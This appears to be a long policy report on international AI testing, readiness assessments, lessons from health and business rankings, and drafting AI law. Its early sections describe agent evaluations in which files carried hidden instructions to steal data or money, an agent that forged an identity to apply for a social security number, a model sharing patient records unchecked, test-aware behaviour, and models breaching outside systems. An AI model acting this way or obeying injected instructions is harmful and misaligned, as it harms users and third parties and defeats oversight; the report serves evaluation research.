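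In July 2025, the testers moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent requests that were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

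A larger closed model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight one about 23%. These figures are hard to interpret as measures of safety, because an agent also failed a harmless task if it refused it or could not use the tools. Incompetence could also raise a score. On the data-leak tasks, the smaller model scored 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and they expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

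Translating the tests for agents was also harder than translating tests for a chatbot, because the testers had to translate parts of the tools as well as the tasks. If they translated a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail. One Hindi task failed because an agent turned Hindi names into English and the tool could not find them.

The two automated graders disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases. For example, some agents started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but a grader sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. With 156 tasks and a single run, a score near 46% has a margin of error of about eight points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

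In the hacking tests, the models attempted each task ten times, which showed how much luck affected the results. On the easier of the two task sets, one model had both passes and failures on 57% of the tasks, and the other model did on 49%. The choice of task set affected scores far more than the wording of the prompt did. One model scored 67.5% on the easier set and 10.5% on the harder one.

Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process and write, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and the network's guidance now cites later British work in which higher limits raised success rates.

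Testers' mistakes caused some of the failures. One prompt misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's.

Even the write-up appears to mix up two models. The detailed analysis shows Model E doing worse as the testers raised its temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, but the key findings attribute this to Model F. The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* also names Model F. The mix-up does little harm here, but a swapped label could badly mislead a government choosing between two models.

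### What the network's members agree on

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, which would help people trust and adopt AI.

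The American government gives somewhat different reasons for taking part. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency, says the US member wants technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The new name suits both governments and describes the joint exercises fairly well, since they were mainly about method from the start. But China is not a member, and a network with this American aim could not easily become a testing body for every country.

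The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out what the members agreed in San Diego and published in February 2026. They want evaluators to state their purpose, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for errors, give margins of error, and consider different languages and cultures. They also want the main findings to be clear to non-specialists.

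They did not agree on whether every evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also left open what evaluators should do first when money is short, which details they should keep secret, how standardised their reports should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

The July 2026 guidance settles few of these questions. It covers automated tests of a model's abilities that use existing task sets, but not agents, attempts to break safeguards, or tests of how a model tends to behave. AISI reports that three members of the network have published their own answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute favours openness, except about details that would help people misuse a model or let developers train on the test. France's institute advises identifying the decision the test should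 inform before designing it, and running cheap tests first. Singapore's institute discusses how to test whole systems in realistic settings. The network plans to work on agents next.

The members have agreed on much of how to run a simple test, but not on what result should worry a government. That question is more political, and a network of technical institutes may never settle it.

### Access, expertise and secrecy

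Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make companies share their models. It relies on their goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). This has worked well for some time, and AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But the arrangement came under strain in September 2026.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted an American review of new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. A foreign tester may therefore need the approval of both the company and its government.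 An international body would have the same problem, and would also have to reassure the company that nearly two hundred governments would not see its secrets.

The American government's own tests of models' hacking abilities are also voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A country or bloc with a large market could require testing before a model is sold there, but the imagined country could not, because a company would lose little if it stayed out.

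Testers can still learn a good deal without a company's help. They can pay for ordinary access to a closed model after its release, or download open-weight models. The AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Testing open-weight models therefore gives a government only a rough and late idea of what closed models can do, and it can't warn a hospital before a new closed model comes out. It also shows what the models that criminals can download are able to do, which may matter more to the police.

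A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, as the UN Panel warned. In the July 2025 exercise, one agent created a false identity, used it to apply for an American social security number, and then advised the user to treat such simulations responsibly. Testers can make their tools more realistic, but a model may notice the test without mentioning it. Measuring this hidden awareness is an unsolved research problem, according to the network's *Best Practice*.

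Few people can do this work. For the 2025 exercises, the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) credits researchers from five organisations, including a university institute and two security companies. Germany decided in June 2026 to create its own institute. Wählisch's *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (2026) noted in September that the government had not yet decided the institute's mandate or what should happen when its researchers find a serious risk. The institute will recruit from the same small pool of people, as would an international laboratory.

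Some tests depend on information that governments keep secret. To check whether a model gives correct advice about a nerve agent, the tester needs to know the correct advice. A government may also want to hide a software flaw that a model has found, because its spies could use the flaw. National testers can share a conclusion and withhold the test tasks, but other countries then have to take the conclusion on trust.

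Safe containment is also expensive. Several models under test in 2026 got into outside organisations' systems, so a laboratory needs isolated computers with no unnecessary internet connection, and staff who can stop a test immediately.

### Three designs for international testing

An international body could coordinate national testers, accredit independent laboratories, or run a laboratory itself. These designs need very different resources.

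| | Coordinating national testers | Accrediting laboratories | Running a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Each national institute makes its own arrangements | Developers give access to an accredited laboratory | The body makes agreements with developers, or a treaty obliges states to secure access |
| Staff | A small secretariat, with specialists on loan | Inspectors who can check a laboratory's methods | Full teams for hacking, biology, languages and computing |
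| Security | Safe channels for sharing tasks and results | Security rules for laboratories, with inspections | Isolated computers and vetted staff |
| Legal powers | Agreements on confidential information | Power to grant and withdraw accreditation, and national laws that recognise it | A treaty or host-country law on access, secrecy and liability |

The existing network already coordinates testing, which costs little and lets members keep their secrets. But if AISI loses access to a model, a secretariat that only coordinates cannot test the model in its place. Countries outside the network learn only what the members publish.

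Accreditation would let a developer test a model once and use the result in many countries. Scale AI, which also sells training data to AI developers, set a partial precedent when it announced a partnership with the American institute to develop new tests. Developers could use these tests voluntarily and share the results with the network "if desired", so a developer could share only its good results. An accrediting body could prevent this by requiring laboratories to report every result.

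A laboratory also has a reason to please the developer that pays it. The body could address this by collecting the fees itself and choosing which laboratory tests which model. A harder problem is that accreditation requires an agreed testing method to inspect laboratories against. The network's guidance could serve for simple automated tests, but nothing equivalent exists yet for agents, which may pose the greater risk.

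With its own laboratory, the body could choose what to test and give every member the same results. It could also test models in languages that national institutes neglect. But this design would be the slowest and most expensive, and the American government could still withhold the newest American models.

In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, Fort (2024) describes a similar trade-off in standard-setting. Fort rates a small group of like-minded states high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a globally inclusive group low on speed and expertise but high on legitimacy. A group that includes both the United States and China falls in between on speed and legitimacy. Fort suggests using several groups for different standards.

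The same approach could work for testing. The present network could continue to develop methods and test the closed models its members can access. A more inclusive body could start with a small laboratory for open-weight models, which it could test without the developers' permission, and let its members choose which languages and harms the tests cover. Accreditation could follow once there are reliable methods for testing agents. This would leave the newest closed models to a few national institutes for now, but an international laboratory without access could not test them before release either.

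### What Kenya gained

Kenya is the only African member of the network, and its part in the exercises gives some idea of what a country without a large testing institute could gain. Singapore ran the fraud and data-leak tests, and supplied annotation guides and a tool for calculating the results. The Kenyan team translated the material into Kiswahili, and graded and analysed the responses. It also helped analyse transcripts from the hacking tests.

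The Kenyan team wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them. Some of the material referred to Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and M-Pesa, its mobile payment service. The other teams translated the tasks, and Singapore's testers replaced the Kenyan references with Indian equivalents in the Hindi version. Kenya therefore had some influence over what everyone tested, which it would not have had if it had only read the final report.

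In Kiswahili, the larger model handled 51% of the tasks safely and the smaller one 20%. The smaller model failed all 29 tasks in which users openly asked for help obtaining or leaking sensitive information. The larger model sometimes shared patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had agreed. The imagined country's health minister would want to know this before connecting an AI agent to hospital records.

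Kenya also learned that it could not yet leave the grading to AI. In February 2025, the automated grader disagreed with people in at most 5% of cases in Kiswahili. In the July tests of agents, the disagreement rate in Kiswahili was 39.6%. The graders and tasks were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a grader that works for a chatbot may not work for an agent.

Testing two models on 156 tasks produced 312 transcripts in each language. At ten minutes per transcript, one person could grade one language's transcripts in about 52 hours, although translating the tasks and tools would take longer. A country with a few dozen AI specialists could do this work, but a secure laboratory for frontier models would be far beyond its means.

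The published results are less useful for buying decisions because Seah and colleagues did not name the models. A Kenyan hospital cannot tell from their report which product to avoid. Leaving out the names may be reasonable in an exercise about methods, but an international body that wanted to help health ministries would have to name the products and repeat the tests when new versions came out.

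A country outside the network can already use some of its work. The testing software from Britain and Singapore is public, as are the prompts from the February 2025 exercise. The imagined country could download both, along with an open-weight model, and start testing. It would still need to translate the prompts and find native speakers who know enough about nursing or fraud to grade the answers.

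## Measuring whether a country is ready to use and govern AI

Kenya's team could join the testing exercises because it had people who could translate, write and grade the tasks. A readiness assessment should help the imagined country's government find out whether it has such people, and which of its other weaknesses to fix first.

Ministers reading these assessments need a list of problems and some idea of what to do about each, while donors and investors choosing between countries would often prefer a single number. Experience in health and business regulation suggests that one assessment cannot easily serve both groups.

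### How an assessment works

Assessors first turn a broad idea, such as good governance of AI, into checkable facts called indicators. These might include whether the country has a data protection law and how many computer science graduates it produces. UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains that the agency's staff began with desk research and broke the subjects of its ethics Recommendation down into indicators, with guidance from an expert group. UNESCO launched the method in December 2022.

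The assessors then look for answers in laws and official statistics. A regulator created by law may never have hired anyone, so they also use interviews and workshops to find out what exists in practice. For India's assessment, UNESCO and its partners consulted more than 600 people and organisations from government, universities, industry and civil society, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*. The assessors may score the answers before they write a report on the gaps, and the government decides how to respond.

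Chile was the first country to finish UNESCO's process. According to indicelatam.cl, the four phases took less than a year. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked directly with a government ministry.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) describes its Artificial Intelligence Landscape Assessment as a modular diagnostic tool meant to lead to a plan of action. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) instead scores each country with its AI Preparedness Index, which combines published statistics on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation.

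| | UNESCO's method | UNDP's assessments | IMF's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | UNESCO's ethics Recommendation | Requests from governments and UNDP's priorities in each country | A common set of statistics |
| Work inside the country | Yes, with the government | Yes, with the government | None needed |
| Main result | A report on the country | A report on the country | Scores that readers can compare |
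| Coverage | About 50 countries some time ago | 26 finished and 10 under way in July 2026 | Most countries |

An index like the IMF's is cheap to update and covers many countries at once, but it can only use statistics that exist for nearly all of them. No international database records, for example, whether a hospital's contract allows the health ministry to test the AI assistant its nurses use, but an assessor in the country can ask to see the contract.

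One drawback of working inside a country is that the government helps to assess itself. UNESCO produced India's report with the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, and with support from a private foundation, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. Working with the government probably gave the assessors better access to officials, but it may also have made them less willing to criticise.

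### What governments have done with the results

UNESCO's figure of about 50 countries, 14 of them in Latin America, predates Uruguay's report, so the number is probably higher now. Bangladesh's report followed in November 2025 and India's in 2026. CADE's *Ghana launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment to guide ethical AI policy* reports that Ghana has also started an assessment to guide its AI policy.

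It is hard to tell how much effect these reports have. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) found that the country had no final national AI strategy and that responsibility was partly fragmented between institutions. But the government was already working on data protection and cybersecurity laws and on guidelines for AI ethics, so adopting them would be weak evidence that the assessment had influenced policy. A law or budget that nobody had planned before the assessment would be stronger evidence.

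UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on the 26 finished assessments and questions the idea of readiness. Governments often acquire AI through ordinary purchases, suppliers' platforms and sector programmes, without ever deciding they are ready for it. The imagined country, whose nurses already use an AI assistant, fits this description. UNDP therefore recommends using assessments to find which weaknesses are holding a country back and where it is becoming dependent on others.

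UNDP's study covers countries whose governments wanted an assessment and where UNDP had reasons to work, so they are not a representative sample. UNDP acknowledges this and does not rank the countries or combine their scores.

ITU's *AI Ready* (2026) sets out a third UN framework, so a small ministry could end up answering similar questions from three agencies unless the agencies share its answers.

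### Five tiers of AI maturity

The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) describes five tiers of AI maturity, intended to match the type of finance to a country's situation. For example, private investors are unlikely to earn enough in the lowest two tiers, so countries there may have to rely on their own revenue, philanthropy or aid.

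| Tier | Typical country | Main steps to the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Little expertise or data, unreliable power and internet, usually no national AI strategy | A minimum of computing, data and skills; a strategy; a national AI centre |
| 1: AI experimenters | Pilot projects in health, schools and farming; basic computing in universities or government | More computing; a choice of priority sectors; stronger data governance |
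| 2: AI ready | National data centres or computing clusters, some start-ups, a strategy in use | Larger-scale computing; funding for start-ups; laws on privacy, discrimination and accountability |
| 3: AI-enabled | Wide use in business and public services, a skilled workforce, stable power and internet | The ability to train large models; frontier research |
| 4: AI developers | Builds its own foundation models and does leading research | None |

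The imagined country falls between tiers 0 and 1. It has a few dozen specialists, which is more than minimal expertise, but no AI law. The tiers have no numerical cut-offs, so two assessors could reasonably disagree about which tier it belongs in.

Computing, skills and law may also improve at different rates, which the tiers do not account for. A country could write a good law on automated decisions long before it has a data centre, or build large data centres without having such a law. Ranking these countries on a single scale means deciding which of these areas matters more.

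The Secretary-General also cites figures from Stanford University's AI index showing that 59% of UN members had no national AI strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, the share was 84%. Many of the countries with a strategy had no clear plan for carrying it out. Strategies are easy to count, but having one is weak evidence that a government can use or govern AI.

### How the choice of weights can reverse a ranking

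Most indices combine their indicators by taking a weighted average. The indicators come in different units, so the compilers first convert each one to a scale from 0 to 100:

*x* = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

They then multiply each converted score by a weight and add up the results:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *S* is the overall score, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the scores on the *n* indicators, and the weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ add up to 1. An example with two invented countries shows how much the results depend on the weights.

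| | Infrastructure | Skills | Law | Overall, weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Overall, weights 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 60 | 30 | 62 | 57 |
| Country B | 50 | 60 | 70 | 58 | 60 |

With the first set of weights, Country A scores 32 + 24 + 6 = 62 and beats Country B, which scores 20 + 24 + 14 = 58. Moving a tenth of the total weight from infrastructure to law puts Country B ahead by 60 to 57, although nothing has changed in either country. Neither set of weights is wrong, because a company choosing where to run a data centre would care more about infrastructure, while a patient harmed by a faulty diagnosis would care more about law.

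Averaging can also hide a weakness behind a strength. Country A scores a respectable 62 overall but only 30 for law, and its government could raise the overall score by buying more computers without changing the law.

Converting indicators to a common scale can also lower a country's score when nothing in that country has changed. Suppose a country has 500 computer science graduates per million people, and values across all countries range from 0 to 2,000. On a scale of 0 to 100, the country scores 25. If the leading country then reaches 2,500, the first country's score falls to 20.

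Compilers can deal with part of this by recalculating the index under many plausible weights and publishing each country's range of ranks. If a country's rank ranges from 40th to 75th, its exact position means very little.

### How health preparedness scores fared against COVID-19

Nobody has yet checked AI readiness scores against a large shock. In 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic gave health researchers the chance to check two assessments of how well countries could handle an epidemic.

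The Joint External Evaluation (JEE) is a voluntary part of the World Health Organization's system for monitoring its health regulations. Outside experts check a country's results in 19 technical areas. The WHO intended the JEE to give each country a baseline for measuring its own progress, not to compare countries. But others averaged the results across the 19 areas into a single "ReadyScore" and used it to compare countries.

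The Global Health Security Index was designed to compare countries. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They used public information to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. In the 2019 edition, the United States came first with 83.5 out of 100, and the average was 40.2.

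*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) compared both scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Countries with better scores tended to report more deaths. The correlation was +0.31 for the index and +0.37 for the JEE, whereas it should have been negative if preparedness saved lives.

When Haider and colleagues took other factors into account, neither score predicted deaths, but age did. The death rate was about 10% higher for each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over. The scores also explained little about how soon countries found their first case, and the number of infected travellers likely to arrive from China explained much more.

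The results also depended on when a study ended. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at major EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between the index and the death rate was +0.52. By the end of 2020 it had disappeared, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

#### Correcting for missing deaths and age

A country with good laboratories and death records counts more of its COVID-19 deaths and also scores better on preparedness. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%. If two countries each had 1,000 deaths and reported them at these rates, the better-prepared country would report 750 and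 the other 90, so the better-prepared country would appear to have had about eight times as many deaths.

Richer countries also tend to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, dealt with both problems in a study of 183 countries. They took estimates of each country's excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) and divided them by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at American rates.

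For example, suppose the American rate is 1 death per 1,000 younger people and 10 per 1,000 older people. The expected number of deaths in a country with 900,000 younger people and 100,000 older people would be 900 + 1,000 = 1,900. If the country had 3,800 excess deaths, its ratio would be 2.

Adjusting for age changed the correlation between the index and excess deaths from +0.11 to −0.39. After the adjustment, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, as the index's creators would have hoped. With national income held constant, a score 5 points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

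The result depended heavily on which estimates of excess deaths the researchers used. Their main estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute. When Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, the relationship disappeared. They pointed out that these two sources rely more on reported deaths. But IHME's figures come from a model too, and if it assumes more unreported deaths where health systems are weak, that assumption may account for part of the correlation. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

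The 2024 study shows the effect of each correction separately. It holds income constant and looks at deaths up to 300 days after a country's first case.

| Measure of the death rate | Global Health Security Index 10% higher | JEE score 10% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 9% higher | 6% higher |
| Corrected for missing deaths | 1% lower | 8% lower |
| Corrected for missing deaths and age | 10% lower | 15% lower |

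Only the 15% figure for the JEE is clearly different from zero, and the 10% figure for the index is borderline. This study also used IHME's estimates, so it does not independently support the earlier one.

#### What the scores were picking up

Even a correct prediction might mean only that rich, well-run countries do better in most emergencies. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality. But the relationship was weaker within advanced and emerging economies analyzed separately, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. The study concluded that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor among similar countries.

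Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes any relationship harder to detect, and few of the poorest countries keep complete death records. Still, other work suggests the same conclusion. In the 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues, the "risk environment" part of the index, which includes government effectiveness, inequality and public trust, had the strongest correlation (−0.59). The correlation for laboratory strength was only −0.14. After all the corrections, the United States, which ranked first in the index, came 41st among 57 high-income countries.

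Geography also mattered. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other countries and territories. Outside the islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. On islands, the score made no meaningful difference. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, probably because they could close their borders.

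Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that the indices should not be judged by how well they predict outcomes. The JEE exists to find gaps that a country can fill, with help from donors if necessary. Filling them is necessary for a good response but does not guarantee one, because leaders can still waste the capacity they have. Stoto and colleagues add that countries cannot hold each other accountable for having good leaders.

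This is a fair defence of the JEE, but it is a weaker defence of a published ranking, because most people who see the United States in first place will expect it to do well. A diagnosis also needs to be tested. Researchers could check whether the gaps evaluators found were real, and whether countries that filled them then did better at the related task, such as confirming an infection within a day.

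AI readiness scores will be harder to test than health preparedness scores, because there is no agreed outcome comparable to deaths. Researchers might count harmful failures of AI in public services, but a country with a good regulator would find and record more of them, so the best-governed countries could again look the worst. To test the scores against these counts, researchers would first need to estimate how many failures each country misses.

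### How the Doing Business ranking changed governments' behaviour

A ranking can change what governments do even if it measures the wrong thing. The best-documented case is the World Bank's Doing Business report, which scored countries on how quickly and cheaply companies could deal with business regulations. The Bank began ranking all the countries in 2006.

In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) collected evidence that governments cared about their position in the World Bank's ranking. Georgia announced it would rise from 100th place into the top 20 in two years, and Russia's president set a target of 20th place by 2018. An Indonesian minister said the government had issued a regulation in response to the Bank's survey.

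More than 50 governments set up committees that used the Doing Business data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with a committee made 2.7 reforms a year on average and rose 11 places in the ranking, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Governments that create a committee are probably keener on reform to begin with, so the committees may not explain the whole difference. But countries with committees also gained about 1.03 places per reform, compared with 0.55 for the others, which suggests that they chose reforms that would improve their ranking.

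Doshi and colleagues also tested whether reform sped up when the rankings began. They looked at four measures of how hard it was to start a business, all of which were already improving. After accounting for that trend, they found that the number of procedures fell by roughly an additional 2% and the cost by roughly an additional 5%, but both estimates are statistically weak. The Bank had published ratings and lists of the best and worst performers before 2006, which would have made any sudden effect harder to detect.

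Their experiment with investors gives a clearer result. They asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and income. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third received no ranking.

On a seven-point scale, the group that saw 30th place was 1.1 points more likely to recommend investing than the group that saw 130th. The group that saw no ranking was almost as positive as the group that saw 30th place, so a bad rank lowered support for investing much more than a good rank raised it. Real investors have far more information, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but a finance minister could reasonably worry about it.

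But the ranking measured rules on paper. Doshi and colleagues cite research that compared it with company surveys and found that some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got them faster than firms in countries ranked high. Unions and the International Labour Organization also objected that the ranking rewarded deregulation and ignored its effects on workers, and the Bank eventually dropped the labour components.

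An AI ranking could easily create similar incentives. If it gave points for having a national strategy, the 59% of countries without one could climb by hiring a consultant to write one in a few weeks, while their hospitals went on using untested products.

#### The end of the ranking

In June 2020, people inside the World Bank reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions' data on China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank paused the report and ordered several reviews. In September 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending the report.

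China ranked 78th in the World Bank's 2018 Doing Business report before the Bank's reviewers corrected the data, according to Khusoko's *World Bank discontinues Ease of Doing Business report* (2021). NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report* says that WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired, concluded that the changes to China's data appeared to result from pressure within the Bank.

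Errors in the Doing Business report may also have spread to other indices. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* notes that several well-known indices, including the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index, used Doing Business figures as components. A reader might therefore mistake agreement among these indices for confirmation when they share the same error.

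The Bank also ranked its own member governments while advising them on how to improve, which gave it a reason to want its advice to succeed when it scored them. Between November 2013 and October 2014, the Doing Business team received more than 160 queries from countries.

### A diagnosis for the country or a score for outsiders

The health and business cases suggest that an international AI body should keep its diagnoses separate from any scores it publishes, because they require different information and give governments different reasons to be honest.

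A government benefits from admitting its weaknesses if it wants an assessment to show what it needs to fix. It has a reason to hide them if the results will appear in a ranking that investors read, and it may exaggerate them if the results decide who gets aid. The UN's five tiers could encourage exaggeration, because a country near the border between tiers 1 and 2 might get easier terms by staying in tier 1.

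| | Diagnosis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The government | Investors, donors, journalists |
| Comparison | The same country a few years ago | Other countries in the same year |
| Level of detail | Each gap separately | One total, perhaps with a few components |
| Evidence | Documents and interviews, some of them confidential | Public data that exist for nearly every country |
| Likely distortion | Politeness towards the government that helped | Reforms aimed at the indicators, or pressure on the data |

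An assessment meant to help a country improve can still be used to rank it against others. The WHO did not intend the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) for comparisons, but its scores used a common scale, so outsiders could average them. An AI body that wants to prevent this could describe each gap in words and report progress against the country's own earlier results. Outsiders could still compile a ranking, but they would have to do their own scoring and defend it.

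Giving up rankings reduces the pressure on governments to act, because a minister can ignore a diagnosis more easily than a humiliating rank. The body could restore some of this pressure by publishing what each government promised after its assessment and, two years later, what it had done. This would come close to reviewing compliance with specific rules, so the body should probably assign it to staff who did not give the advice.

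If the body publishes scores, it should release the data and the formula, show how the rankings change under different weights, and let outside auditors see every late change to a country's figures. It should leave it to others to advise countries on how to raise their scores.

In the imagined country, a useful diagnosis would show the health minister that the hospitals' contracts do not allow independent testing, that two people at the university could run the tests, and that no law requires suppliers to report dangerous errors. An overall score of 43 out of 100 would be of little use because it would leave out these details. The minister could renegotiate the contracts and hire the two testers fairly soon, but writing the missing law would require parliamentary drafters who know what to put in it.

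## Helping states turn AI norms into domestic law

The health minister of the imagined country now wants a law that makes suppliers report dangerous errors. The parliamentary drafters have never written anything about AI, but an outside body could send them an experienced lawyer and a sample text within weeks. International organisations have given this kind of help with laws on chemical weapons and computer crime for about 20 years. Their records suggest that writing the draft is one of the easier steps, and that getting it through parliament and into use takes much longer.

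### The steps from an international text to an enforced rule

The government first chooses which norm to implement. Its lawyers then list every obligation in that norm and, beside each one, any domestic law that already covers it. Existing law often covers more than ministers expect, because rules on negligence, consumer protection and medicines can apply to AI without mentioning it.

The lawyers then have to decide how to fill the gaps. A new statute can create offences, inspection powers and a budget, but it needs parliamentary time. Amending an old statute is usually quicker. A minister can often issue regulations without a vote if a statute allows it. The quickest option is a clause that refers to a technical standard, which leaves the detail to the organisation that wrote the standard.

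| Step | What an outside body can supply | What only the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the norm | An account of what each norm would require | Decide which commitments are worth the cost |
| Compare it with existing law | A checklist, and a lawyer who has done this elsewhere | Find the relevant laws and explain how local courts read them |
| Choose the legal instrument | Examples from similar legal systems | Decide what needs a vote in parliament |
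| Draft | Model clauses and comments on drafts | Fit the text to the constitution and the national language |
| Consult | Money for meetings and translation | Hear hospitals, companies and patients, and settle their disputes |
| Enact | Briefings for legislators | Find a majority and a place on the timetable |
| Name and fund a regulator | Cost estimates and temporary funding | Grant powers, independence and a permanent budget |
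| Train judges and inspectors | Courses, sample cases, visiting experts | Release staff for training and keep them afterwards |
| Enforce | Technical help with a hard investigation | Investigate, punish and hear appeals |

An outside body can supply documents, money and experts' time for every step. The state mostly has to make decisions that somebody will oppose, such as funding the regulator by cutting another agency's budget.

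### Three norms to start from

#### The Framework Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states (Council of Europe, 2024).

In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and one ratification, by the European Union in May. The treaty needed four more ratifications, and three had to come from Council of Europe member states because the EU is not a member. Even if all four arrived by the end of December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

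The imagined country cannot sign the treaty now, because only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the other states that helped negotiate it may do so. Once the treaty is in force, the Council of Europe may invite other states to join if every existing party agrees. The signatories from outside Europe are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, and no African state has signed.

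A country that has not joined the treaty can still copy its rules. The treaty encourages its parties to help such countries act consistently with it, which gives assistance a legal basis but does not require it. A Cambridge University Press article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argues that the treaty's principles can guide the interpretation of human rights standards more widely. If judges accept this, the principles could influence rulings in some courts before parliament legislates.

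#### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO's members adopted its Recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, so the imagined country has probably already accepted it. The text covers 11 policy areas, including health, education, data and the environment, and recommends that governments introduce ethical impact assessments.

Its breadth makes it more useful for planning than for drafting laws, because a principle such as fairness doesn't specify who must do what, by when, or what happens if they don't.

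#### ISO and IEC standards

Engineers and auditors write technical standards as instructions. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and a company can be certified against it. ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people. A single sentence in a regulation could require suppliers to follow either standard.

ISO and IEC sell their standards, often for more than 100 Swiss francs each. If a law required 300 hospitals and suppliers to follow three standards priced at 150 francs each, they would pay 135,000 francs in total just to read their legal duties, and certification would cost far more. Citizens who wanted to check a hospital's conduct against the standards would have to buy them too.

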